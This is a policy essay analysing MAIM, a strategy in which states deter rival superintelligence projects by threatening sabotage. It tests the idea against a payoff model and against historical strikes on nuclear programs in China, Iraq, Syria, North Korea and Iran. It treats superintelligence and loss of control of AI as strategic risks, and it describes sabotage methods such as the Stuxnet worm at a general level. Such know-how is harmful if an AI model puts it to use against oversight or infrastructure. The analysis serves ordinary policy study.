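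This second answer changes what MAIM is supposed to achieve. If the builder keeps going, the threatener must carry out a campaign of sabotage, with all its dangers. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to postpone a dangerous project for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise find mutual deterrence attractive as an alternative to racing because it would slow both sides. An attack that causes only delay may be worthwhile for that purpose.

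MIRI doubts that delay would deter anyone who expected lasting dominance. A developer that notices tampering can restart from an earlier, sound copy of its model. A worm that attacks the hardware will probably not reach all of it before someone turns off the power. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. To deter a highly motivated builder, the threatener would have to escalate to punishment, which carries the greatest risk of a wider war. MIRI allows that cautious leaders might still be deterred by a high chance of wasting a huge investment. It also warns that governments may let private companies keep developing superintelligence for fear of losing the race.

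Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the idea that deterrence always needs a precise red line. American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without saying exactly where the line is, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have other reasons for restraint. But ambiguity can help deter a builder that advances in small steps. Suppose a step is worth 5 and has a 30% chance of provoking an attack that does 20 in harm. Its expected value is −1, so the builder waits. The same risk would not deter a single leap worth 85.

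### Would restraint be safe?

MAIM has the most difficulty with assurance, because the high stakes that make its threat believable also make the threatener reluctant to accept much risk. If superintelligence endangers the threatener's survival and raises L from 80 to 400, the threatener will tolerate at most an 11% chance of a secret crossing, as in the Iraq example.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that each state would watch the other with near paranoia, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." As in their reply to Arnold, Hendrycks and Khoja attribute this danger to the race itself, and they expect transparency and a clear escalation ladder to reduce it. Those measures would be limited at first because AI projects are hard to observe, the subject of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

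MIRI argues that the plan for transparency is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections a threatener may not know which projects to threaten. The threatener could get around this by threatening other valuable assets until the rival admits inspectors. The rival, however, would have good reason to resist such blackmail and to doubt that one concession would end it. A state could also start from what its spies already know, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, but the plan would then depend on the spies being right before inspections begin.

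In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes reversing MAIM's central promise by having the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would watch the other closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and protect its society and AI industry from attack. He calls this "Resilient Equilibrium." Frelinger and Mueller similarly advise the United States to focus on avoiding disaster, whatever course AI takes, rather than trying to win or slow the race.

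Mazarr's plan depends on AI improving as gradually and unevenly as he predicts, so that no single advance lets one state dominate the other. In the game, that makes L small. If L is 20, no threat of sabotage is credible, but the threatener loses only 20 when the builder finishes. If Mazarr is wrong and L is 80, resilience may still prevent an attack. Lowering p to 0.3 would reduce pL to 24, below the cost of 30, but the threatener would then have to accept a loss of 80, the outcome MAIM is meant to prevent.

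### Putting the positions into the game

Each position changes one or two numbers in the original example. The values below are invented to represent the arguments.

| View of MAIM | Change | Credibility | Builder's payoff if it crosses and the threatener attacks | Assurance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders: projects are exposed | p = 0.9 | 72 > 30 | −25 | 21.6 < 30 | Builder stops, no attack |
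| Wildeford and Delaney: an attack risks nuclear war | k = 75 | 56 < 75 | −5 | 16.8 < 75 | Builder crosses, threatener accepts |
| Rehman and colleagues: the builder has nothing to lose | c = 0, d = 0 | 56 > 30 | 30 | 16.8 < 30 | Builder crosses, threatener attacks |
| MIRI: the stakes are immense | V = 500, L = 400 | 280 > 30 | 115 | 84 > 30 | Builder crosses, and the threatener attacks either way |
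| Mazarr: gains are gradual | L = 20 | 14 < 30 | −5 | 4.2 < 30 | Builder crosses, threatener accepts a small loss |

The critics predict different failures. Wildeford and Delaney's main fear about credibility implies that the threatener would back down, while Rehman and colleagues' point about the builder's losses implies that the threatener would have to attack. The fourth row is the most awkward for MAIM, because *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the stakes as immense. With V at 500 and L at 400, the threatener would need an attack at least 93% reliable to deter the builder. It would also leave a compliant builder alone only if it put the chance of a secret crossing below about 8%. A larger k would relax the second requirement, but the damage to the threatener from retaliation would not help deter the builder.

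Whether MAIM is worth trying also depends on the alternatives. Barnett and Scher rate a world of threatened sabotage as having a high risk of war, a moderate risk of losing control of AI and of locking in bad values, and a low risk of misuse. They rate an American national project to win the race as equally likely to cause war and worse on loss of control and lock-in. They rate an internationally agreed halt as better on both war and loss of control, but difficult to implement. These ratings are judgments that aren't based on a model. Barnett and Scher prefer the halt.

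### Has any government adopted it?

As of late 2026, no government is known to have adopted or formally rejected MAIM. Early that year, Mazarr judged that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in terms of MAIM. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the most capable model, and did not expect a sudden strategic defeat.

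American policy has moved closer to the kind of bid MAIM is meant to deter. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

States may have the means to sabotage each other's AI projects, but MIRI points out that, apart from export controls, nobody has yet seen them threaten or attempt sabotage to stop AI progress. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that MAIM already exists by default. Covert sabotage could have escaped notice, but a threat cannot deter a builder that has not noticed it.

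## Attacks considered and carried out on other nuclear programs

Governments have planned attacks on nuclear programs since the Second World War. To study when such attacks happen, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons.

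States were more likely to attack a nuclear program, or seriously plan to, if they had a history of violent conflict with the builder, if the builder was highly autocratic, or if the two had divergent foreign policy interests. In the sabotage game, all three factors would raise L, the threatener's loss from the finished weapon. According to *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, the prospect of retaliation and the fear of international condemnation, both part of k, did not deter states.

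Fuhrmann and Kreps reported an estimate of 2.845 for violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.006. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 4.8. Other researchers reran the data and code in 2020 and got the same figure, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases. Deciding whether a government "seriously considered" an attack takes judgment and depends on which archives are open.

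The finding about retaliation and condemnation fits poorly with some individual cases. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, attributes American restraint toward China and North Korea partly to the military consequences of an attack. In the 1980s, Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. India never attacked, partly because its officials feared "the international community would condemn us." The way the study counts cases may explain part of the discrepancy. A government that plans an attack but holds back after thinking about retaliation still counts as having seriously considered one. The prospect of retaliation or condemnation could therefore have little effect on whether governments plan attacks but a large effect on whether they carry them out.

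A history of violent conflict between two countries seems to matter most for attacks that are carried out. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel against countries it had fought in several wars. They inferred that an attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage suggested, but Iran was later attacked. Sobek, Foster and Robison found that a country's progress toward the bomb is also linked to the outbreak of armed conflict, as the argument about shifts in power predicts.

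### What the attacks achieved

The table lists the main attacks that Fuhrmann describes.

| Attack | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allies on a heavy-water plant in Norway, 1942–44 | World war | The first raid failed, and bombing in 1943 set production back a few months |
| Iran on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1980 | Iran-Iraq War | Minor damage |
| Israel on Osirak, 1981 | Peacetime | Reactor destroyed |
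| Iraq on Iran's Bushehr power plant, from 1984 | Iran-Iraq War | Varying damage to an unfinished plant |
| United States on Iraqi facilities, 1991 | Gulf War | Some plants heavily damaged, others missed or unknown to the attackers |
| United States on an Iraqi enrichment plant, 1993 | Dispute over inspections | One enrichment method significantly curtailed |
| United States and Britain on Iraq, 1998 | Dispute over inspections | Only one plant relevant to the nuclear program targeted |
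| Israel on Syria's al Kibar reactor, 2007 | Peacetime | Reactor heavily damaged |

In a companion study of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the peacetime strikes delayed the targeted programs, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because they often missed or the attacker did not know where the important facilities were. Israel's two targets, Iraq and Syria, were easier because each had concentrated its work at one site.

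The successful attacks came well before a bomb was imminent, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify under international law. A threatener that strikes early is more likely to succeed but has less evidence that the builder would ever have finished.

### China and the missing partner

The United States had been seeking Soviet help against China's nuclear program for more than a year by September 1964, when President Johnson's advisers decided against a unilateral attack. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs had listed ways to coerce China, from diplomatic pressure to a tactical nuclear weapon. They considered open military force unrealistic but thought that Soviet cooperation could be "the difference between escalation and quick acquiescence," according to *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson 2000).

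Such a partner lowers k in the sabotage game. Suppose the United States would lose 60 by attacking alone and 40 by attacking with Soviet support. If the attack would avert an expected loss of 56, the threat is credible only with Soviet support.

President Kennedy suggested giving up a planned NATO nuclear force that Moscow disliked in return for Soviet cooperation against China's nuclear program, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, ask whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the program or accept American action. Khrushchev answered that a China with nuclear weapons would become "more restrained". Agreeing to move against another communist state would also have been politically very difficult for him. The Soviet Union itself seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities during a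 border crisis in 1969, when China already had nuclear weapons.

The Americans also looked for a way to attack without being identified. Kennedy talked of "an anonymous airplane", and Taiwan offered commandos. Kennedy doubted that aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men to a site as distant as Baotou without being shot down. Robert Johnson of the State Department judged that a team of 100 could cause great damage but not destroy a facility completely, and that several facilities might have to be attacked at almost the same time. Covert action thus had a lower k than a bombing campaign, but a lower p.

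His studies also lowered the estimate of L, because he expected China to remain cautious. Robert Komer, a White House aide, wrote that if this was right, there would be "less incentive" to attack. The State Department had already begun trying to reduce L itself. A declassified plan from 1962, published by Burr and Richelson, set out a publicity campaign to play down a Chinese test, including articles that the CIA would place in the press without revealing their source.

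In early September 1964 William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, suggested that Rusk hint in a speech at preventive action against China's nuclear program. Robert Johnson replied that a warning would help China foil an attack and give it a justification for building the bomb. The United States never publicly threatened to attack, so China's test does not show that a clear threat would have failed.

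### Israel's attack on Osirak

After diplomacy failed, Israel warned publicly that it might take "other actions" against Osirak, the reactor Iraq had bought from France, according to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. Saboteurs damaged the reactor's core in a French warehouse in 1979, and assassins killed three scientists working on the project. Iraq and France continued the project. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it began operating.

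Whether this delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on how much plutonium Iraq could have obtained from the reactor. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* collects several estimates. The last column assumes a bomb needs 5 kilograms of plutonium, although Iraq might have needed more.

| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Time to collect 5 kilograms |
|---|---|---|
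| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | About 1 kg | About 5 years |

Iraq would also have had to hide the work. Diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times in a plant where French technicians were always present. If they had noticed, France could have cut off the fuel.

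After the raid, Saddam Hussein released a leading nuclear physicist from prison and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. By Reiter's figures, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors could confirm that Osirak had been destroyed while a secret uranium enrichment program went ahead elsewhere.

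Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on new Iraqi sources and concluded that the attack triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later, Iraq was still on the threshold of being able to build a nuclear weapon. Reiter writes that Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build one in 1979. The two accounts are compatible if nobody had organized the work to carry out that order, and scientists interviewed after 2003 did describe a program without direction.

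Jeremy Tamsett argues that the raid on Osirak must have caused an important delay because Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that Iraq had not solved other weapon design problems by then, so it would probably have had no bomb even with the reactor. Neither can observe what would have happened without the raid, but Tamsett's argument holds only if Osirak was a much better source of plutonium than most of the estimates suggest.

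In the sabotage game, an attack is assumed not to change how much the builder values the weapon. Suppose an attack raises this value, V, from 100 to 150, and the builder disperses its work so that the next attack has only a 50% chance of success. With the other values unchanged, crossing the line under threat of attack is worth 0.5 × 150 − 20 − 15 = 40 to the builder, compared with −5 before. An attack can therefore prove that the threatener will carry out its threat and still leave the builder harder to deter.

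Osirak was under international safeguards when Israel attacked it. Israel did not trust the safeguards, but attacking an inspected reactor gave Iraq little reason to think that accepting inspectors would protect its next facility.

### North Korea in 1994

North Korea could answer an attack with a war on the Korean peninsula. After international inspectors found irregularities at its nuclear plants and sought wider access, it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States strongly considered bombing. William Perry, then secretary of defense, later said that Washington had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop the program. General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in South Korea, warned that after an attack like the one on Osirak, the North Koreans "will be coming south."

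Suppose an attack carries a 20% chance of a war in which the threatener would lose 200. This adds 40 to k, raising it from 30 to 70. The attack would avert an expected loss of only 56, so the threat is empty. If the threatener's loss from a North Korean bomb were 120 instead of 80, the attack would avert 84, and the threat would be credible despite the risk of war. Perry's statement implies that the stakes were high enough for this, but he made it after the crisis, when no one could test it.

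The Agreed Framework ended the 1994 crisis over North Korea's nuclear program without an attack, but only for a time, and North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006. North Korea's army may have deterred the United States from attacking in 1994, and fear of an American attack may have helped persuade North Korea to accept the agreement. Because the agreement also offered rewards, the outcome alone cannot show how much the threat contributed.

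### Syria's hidden reactor

A threat had no chance to work in Syria's case because both the program and the plan to attack it were secret. Syria was building a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help. In 2007 the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush recalled in his memoir that the mission would have been easy for the air force, but that bombing a country "with no warning or announced justification would create severe blowback." Israel carried out the attack itself that September.

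A threatener that has found a hidden site must choose between warning the builder and attacking by surprise. If a surprise attack costs 30 and has a 95% chance of success, and L is 80, the threatener's expected loss is 34. If it warns first and the builder refuses to give up the site, better defenses might cut the chance of success to 70%, raising the expected loss to 54. If giving up the site would remove the danger entirely, a warning is worthwhile only when the threatener thinks there is more than a 37% chance that the builder will comply. That threshold rises to 59% if the attack costs 10 instead of 30, so a threatener with an easy target has less reason to attempt deterrence.

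Few leaders condemned the raid, so Bush may have overestimated the backlash, though an American attack might have provoked more. Syria bulldozed what was left of the site. The Arms Control Association article treats Syria as an exception to the lesson of Osirak, because bombing can end a program if the country lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild. In the model of delay, T would then be too long for another attempt to be worthwhile.

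### What a count of attacks cannot measure

The record of attacks considered and carried out doesn't show how often threats of attack succeed. When a threat succeeds, there is no attack to count, and if it discourages a state early enough, there is no program to count either. The same record can therefore result whether threats succeed often or rarely.

| | Fear of attack deters most states | Fear of attack deters nobody |
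|---|---|---|
| States that would otherwise build | 100 | 20 |
| States deterred | 80 | 0 |
| Programs that historians can find | 20 | 20 |
| Programs attacked | 10 | 10 |

In each of two hypothetical worlds, half of all known programs are attacked. The threat of attack deters 80% of potential builders in the first world and none in the second. The builders that remain visible in the first world are the ones that were hardest to deter, so studying only them would make the threat look weaker than it is.

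Attackers select their targets too. Suppose an attack would have a 90% chance of stopping any program in one half of all programs and a 30% chance of stopping any in the other half. With L at 80 and k at 30, a threatener attacks only programs in the first half, because attacking one in the second would avert an expected loss of only 24, which is less than k. The recorded success rate is then 90%, although the average across all programs would be 60%. Israel's raids on two single-site programs are therefore a poor guide to attacks on dispersed ones.

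The same problem affects claims that one attack deters other builders. The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* disputes the strategist Matthew Kroenig's argument that bombing Iran warned leaders everywhere against starting illegal weapons programs. If Kroenig is right, most of the evidence will be programs that never begin. The opposite effect is easier to see because hidden facilities are eventually discovered. According to Reiter, Iraq, North Korea and Iran all learned from Osirak to disperse and conceal their facilities.

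Better evidence that threats of attack deter nuclear programs would have to come from inside the threatened governments. The most convincing would be records from the time showing that leaders who wanted a weapon and could pursue one slowed or dropped the work because they feared an attack. Historians would also have to rule out other explanations, such as sanctions, a shortage of money or an ally's promise of protection. A change of plan soon after a threat would be weaker evidence, since the government may also have had other reasons for it.

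In the 1970s, the Soviet Union detected apparent preparations for a South African nuclear test and asked the United States to help attack one of South Africa's main nuclear plants, according to Fuhrmann. The United States did not agree. South African records might show whether the country's leaders knew of the proposal and whether it affected their plans.

Such records would also show when a threat partly succeeded, for example by leading a builder to move its work underground and take five years longer, even if it never considered stopping. But governments that still have secret programs, or hope to restart them, rarely open their archives. Much of what historians know about Iraq's program comes from documents and interviews that became available only after an invasion, and Libya's government records have disappeared.

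## Iran: red lines, sabotage and war

Iran's archives are closed too, but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have published figures on its nuclear program several times a year for two decades. The IAEA is the UN body that checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons. Its figures show how close Iran was to a bomb each time another state threatened or attacked it.

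Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power plants usually need 3 to 5%, and weapons need about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas. Most of the work comes early, so uranium at 60% has already had about 99% of the enrichment it needs for a bomb. Iran has always called its program peaceful, but the IAEA and Western governments believe it had an organized weapons program until 2003, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*.

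### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, infected the equipment controlling the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. It made the centrifuges spin too fast and then too slowly while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it.

Outside analysts estimated that the Stuxnet worm destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The IAEA counted 4,920 centrifuges running in May 2009 and 3,772 in August 2010, but 4,816 by early November 2010. These machines often broke down anyway, so the worm may not explain the whole drop. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium meanwhile grew from about 1,800 kilograms in the autumn of 2009 to about 3,200 a year later. Some American officials thought Stuxnet had set Iran back 18 months or more,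 which could be true only if Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster.

Stuxnet was a poor deterrent, however long it delayed Iran's nuclear program. Nobody had told Iran what would trigger the attack or what would end it, and Iran may have gone months without knowing that it was under attack.

### The line of 2012

On 27 September 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a drawing of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a red line across it. He wanted to stop Iran before it had enough 20% enriched uranium for a bomb, 20% being the last stage before weapons grade. He gave no quantity, but analysts estimated that a bomb would take about 240 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to that level. The table compares that figure with the amount the IAEA found in Iran's stock.

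| IAEA report | Gas enriched to 20% | Share of 240 kg |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 91 kg | 38% |
| November 2012 | 135 kg | 56% |
| February 2013 | 167 kg | 70% |
| May 2013 | 182 kg | 76% |
| November 2013 | 196 kg | 82% |

By November 2013 Iran had produced about 410 kilograms in all. It would have passed the line months earlier if it had kept everything as gas, but it had turned about half into an oxide for reactor fuel, which would take extra time to use in a weapon.

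This is the best evidence that a red line restrained Iran. In October 2012 Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, offered three possible explanations for the conversion: talk of an attack had deterred Iran, Iran wanted to avoid a crisis before the American election, or it was trying to show the IAEA that it was complying. But Iran had begun the conversion in December 2011 and had fed about 71 kilograms into the process by August 2012. Netanyahu's speech therefore cannot have prompted it, though earlier Israeli threats might have.

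In November 2013 Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium to 20% and to dilute or convert its remaining 20% gas in return for limited sanctions relief. That relief helped secure the agreement, and the threat of attack may have helped too.

### A year of warning, then a week

The agreement that Iran reached with six powers in July 2015 allowed it to keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas, enriched to at most 3.67%. Iran also had to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges and stop enriching uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. American officials expected these limits to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. Estimates of the further time needed to build the weapon itself ranged from a few months to more than a year.

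President Trump withdrew from the agreement on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within its limits. Iran kept to them for another year and then exceeded them one at a time. In late 2020, days after assassins killed a leading nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20% and an end to the extra inspections Iran had accepted. An explosion damaged Natanz on 11 April 2021, and Iran blamed Israel. Within days Iran was enriching to 60%, which its president, Hassan Rouhani, called a response to the attack. Iran may have been planning the step anyway, but the sabotage did not deter it.

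From February 2021, inspectors could also no longer visit the workshops where Iran made centrifuges, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

| When | Time to make weapons-grade uranium for one bomb |
|---|---|
| Before the 2015 agreement | 2 to 3 months |
| Under the agreement | At least a year |
| February 2023 | About 12 days |
| November 2024 | A week or less |

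The first three figures are American officials' estimates. The last comes from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report November 2024* (2024), which warned that inspectors might not detect such a breakout promptly if Iran delayed them. The uranium would be ready before anyone could attack, so a red line at 90% enrichment no longer met the timing condition. A threatener could instead rely on spies to detect work on the weapon itself, or attack earlier.

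### The attacks of June 2025

The IAEA estimated that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% grew from about 182 kilograms in late October 2024 to 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan as place of interest* cites an IAEA yardstick by which this was enough for 10 weapons if enriched further. Iran's enriched uranium of all grades came to 9,874.9 kilograms, almost 49 times the 2015 agreement's limit.

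The IAEA (2024) reported that it had verified all but 8 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60% and was regularly inspecting the plants at Natanz and Fordow.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement by failing to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. The United States and Iran were due to hold a sixth round of nuclear talks on 15 June.

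Israel bombed Iran from 13 to 24 June. American aircraft and missiles hit Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. The IAEA judged that the attacks had affected an unfinished reactor at Khondab and seven facilities that contained nuclear material, including every enrichment plant known to be operating.

Officials disagreed at once about how much the attacks had achieved.

| Who | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
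| President Trump | 22 June | Enrichment plants "obliterated" |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked preliminary report | 24 June | A delay of a few months |
| CIA director John Ratcliffe | 25 June | Key facilities destroyed, with years needed to rebuild them |
| IAEA head Rafael Grossi | Late June | Some enrichment possible again within months |
| Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell | 2 July | A delay of one to two years |

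Some of these estimates are compatible, because rebuilding an industry takes longer than starting a few surviving centrifuges. The shorter time matters more if Iran still has its 60% uranium, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated in 2024 that four groups of advanced centrifuges could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in a week. One such group at a hidden site would need about four weeks.

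Most of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, and Dawn reports that the IAEA and Western powers also believe most of it is intact. Before the war, Iran kept much of it in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), but not what the vehicles were carrying.

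### From sanctions to a second war

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025 for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on 9 September on how inspections could resume. But Britain, France and Germany had already begun restoring the UN sanctions that the 2015 agreement had lifted, and these came back into force on 28 September. The restored resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment, but Iran, Russia and China deny that they are valid.

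Inspectors visited several undamaged facilities that autumn. On 20 November the IAEA's board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran ended the September arrangement the same day. The Arms Control Association notes that Iranian officials said enrichment had stopped because of the damage. Inspectors could not check this.

On 2 February 2026 Iran wrote to the IAEA that continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that removing the threats would create the conditions for more cooperation. According to the IAEA, Grossi replied the next day that Iran's obligations could not depend on the threats being removed. Iran's adversaries, however, wanted inspections first, before they would consider it safe to leave Iran alone.

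The United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, and technical discussions were due to follow in Vienna in the week of 2 March. Meanwhile, President Trump was massing forces in the region and threatening new military action (Cyprus Mail, *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan*, 2026).

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. They killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials. American aims at first included regime change. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American allies in the Gulf, and blocked trade through the Strait of Hormuz.

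Nuclear sites were only a small part of this war. The IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to the heavy-water plant at Khondab, and damage to a structure about 350 meters from the reactor at the Bushehr power plant.

A ceasefire began on 8 April, and on 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war. According to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), Iran would at least have to dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently. The United States could withdraw a waiver quickly, but Iran could reverse the dilution only by enriching the uranium again. Fighting resumed on 8 July, after Iranian attacks on merchant ships in the strait. Iran accused the United States of breaking the memorandum.

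### The program at the end of 2026

In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was, whether it contained nuclear material, or what state it was in, and was "increasingly concerned" (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Its only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, and Iran had still not said what had happened to the highly enriched uranium (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Bushehr is a special case because Iran allows inspections there at Russia's insistence, according to FDD (2026), a Washington institute that favors pressure on Iran.

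Four Western governments, including the United States, argued that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors away. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) records that in September, after more than a year of delays, the four proposed reporting Iran's noncompliance to the UN Security Council. Grossi suggested that Iran restore access in "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

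A round of talks with Qatari mediators ended with altered proposals but no breakthrough, according to Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish with no breakthrough* (2026). A week later, Trump gave his clearest sign yet that diplomacy might avert more fighting, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026). By 21 November the talks had stalled over the enriched uranium, webindia123 reported in *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Iran said the uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

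### Four lines, three of them crossed

Iran's adversaries never agreed on a single line.

| Line | Who drew it | Iran's position in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No enrichment | UN Security Council from 2006, and the United States again in May 2025 | Over it since 2006, apart from the years when the 2015 agreement allowed some enrichment |
| At most 300 kg of gas, enriched to 3.67% | The 2015 agreement | Over it since 2019 |
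| Less than about 240 kg of gas enriched to 20% | Israel in 2012 | Over it since early 2022 |
| No nuclear weapon | The United States under successive presidents | Short of it, according to American intelligence |

The figures in the third row need converting because the IAEA reported the weight of the gas in 2012 but now reports only the weight of the uranium in it. The 184.1 kilograms of 20% uranium that Iran had in June 2025 would make about 272 kilograms of gas, which is over Netanyahu's line even without the 60% uranium. Iran had almost as much 20% uranium by February 2022, more than three years before Israel launched its bombing campaign.

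The red lines also required different things of Iran. The American line against a weapon was deterrent, while the demand for no enrichment was compellent and meant shutting down an industry that Iran had spent decades building. Before the June 2025 attack the United States was making both demands at once, and an Iranian leader could not have known which one would determine whether Iran would be bombed.

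### Did Iran believe the threat?

Iran built Fordow inside a mountain and dug tunnels at Isfahan. These precautions are evidence that it took the possibility of an attack seriously, but they also made an attack less likely to succeed.

After 2022 Iran had some reason to doubt Israel's threat, because it had passed the 2012 red line without an Israeli bombing campaign. The balance changed in the autumn of 2024, when Israel killed the leader of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally on Israel's border, and destroyed much of Iran's air defense. Netanyahu later said that he had ordered preparations that November for an attack on Iran's nuclear program.

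Suppose, in the game, that an attack in 2022 would have brought Israel losses of 60, because of Hezbollah's rockets, and had a 50% chance of success. With L at 80, it would have averted an expected loss of only 40, so the threat would not have been credible. If the events of 2024 cut the losses from attacking to 30 and raised the chance of success to 70%, an attack would avert an expected loss of 56 and the threat would be credible. But Israel would now also attack a compliant Iran if it thought the chance of a secret crossing was above 54%, whereas in 2022 it would not have attacked even if it had been certain of one.

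### For crossing or for being near

Netanyahu said on 13 June 2025 that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and had recently taken new steps toward a weapon. The US director of national intelligence had testified in March that Iran was not building one and that Khamenei had not restarted the weapons program suspended in 2003. On the American evidence, Iran was near the line but had not crossed it. Israel may have had later or better information, but it has not published enough for outsiders to judge.

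Iran's closeness to a bomb was dangerous in itself when breakout would take only a week. Iran may have seen its 60% uranium as something it could trade for sanctions relief in the talks, but the same stock gave Israel a reason not to wait.

The attack of February 2026 is even harder to connect to the crossing of a red line. Iran said it was no longer enriching, and its known plants were damaged. The IAEA had seen activity at Natanz and Fordow in satellite images but could not tell what it was for. The attackers might have feared a secret restart, but inspectors could neither confirm nor rule one out, and a builder cannot prevent an attack based on that kind of fear by staying behind a red line.

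### Talks without safety

Both wars began with another meeting already scheduled, two days away in June 2025 and only days away in February 2026. The memorandum of June 2026 held for three weeks. That September, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Najafi, told the board, "Once again, aggression followed diplomacy" (*Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, 2026).

His complaint leaves out that in 2025 Trump gave Iran about 60 days to reach a deal and warned of possible military action otherwise. Iran could not reasonably treat the talks as a promise of safety while it kept enriching uranium. The complaint also leaves out that Iran increased its stock of enriched uranium during the negotiations, which made delay look dangerous to the other side, and that the July fighting followed Iranian attacks.

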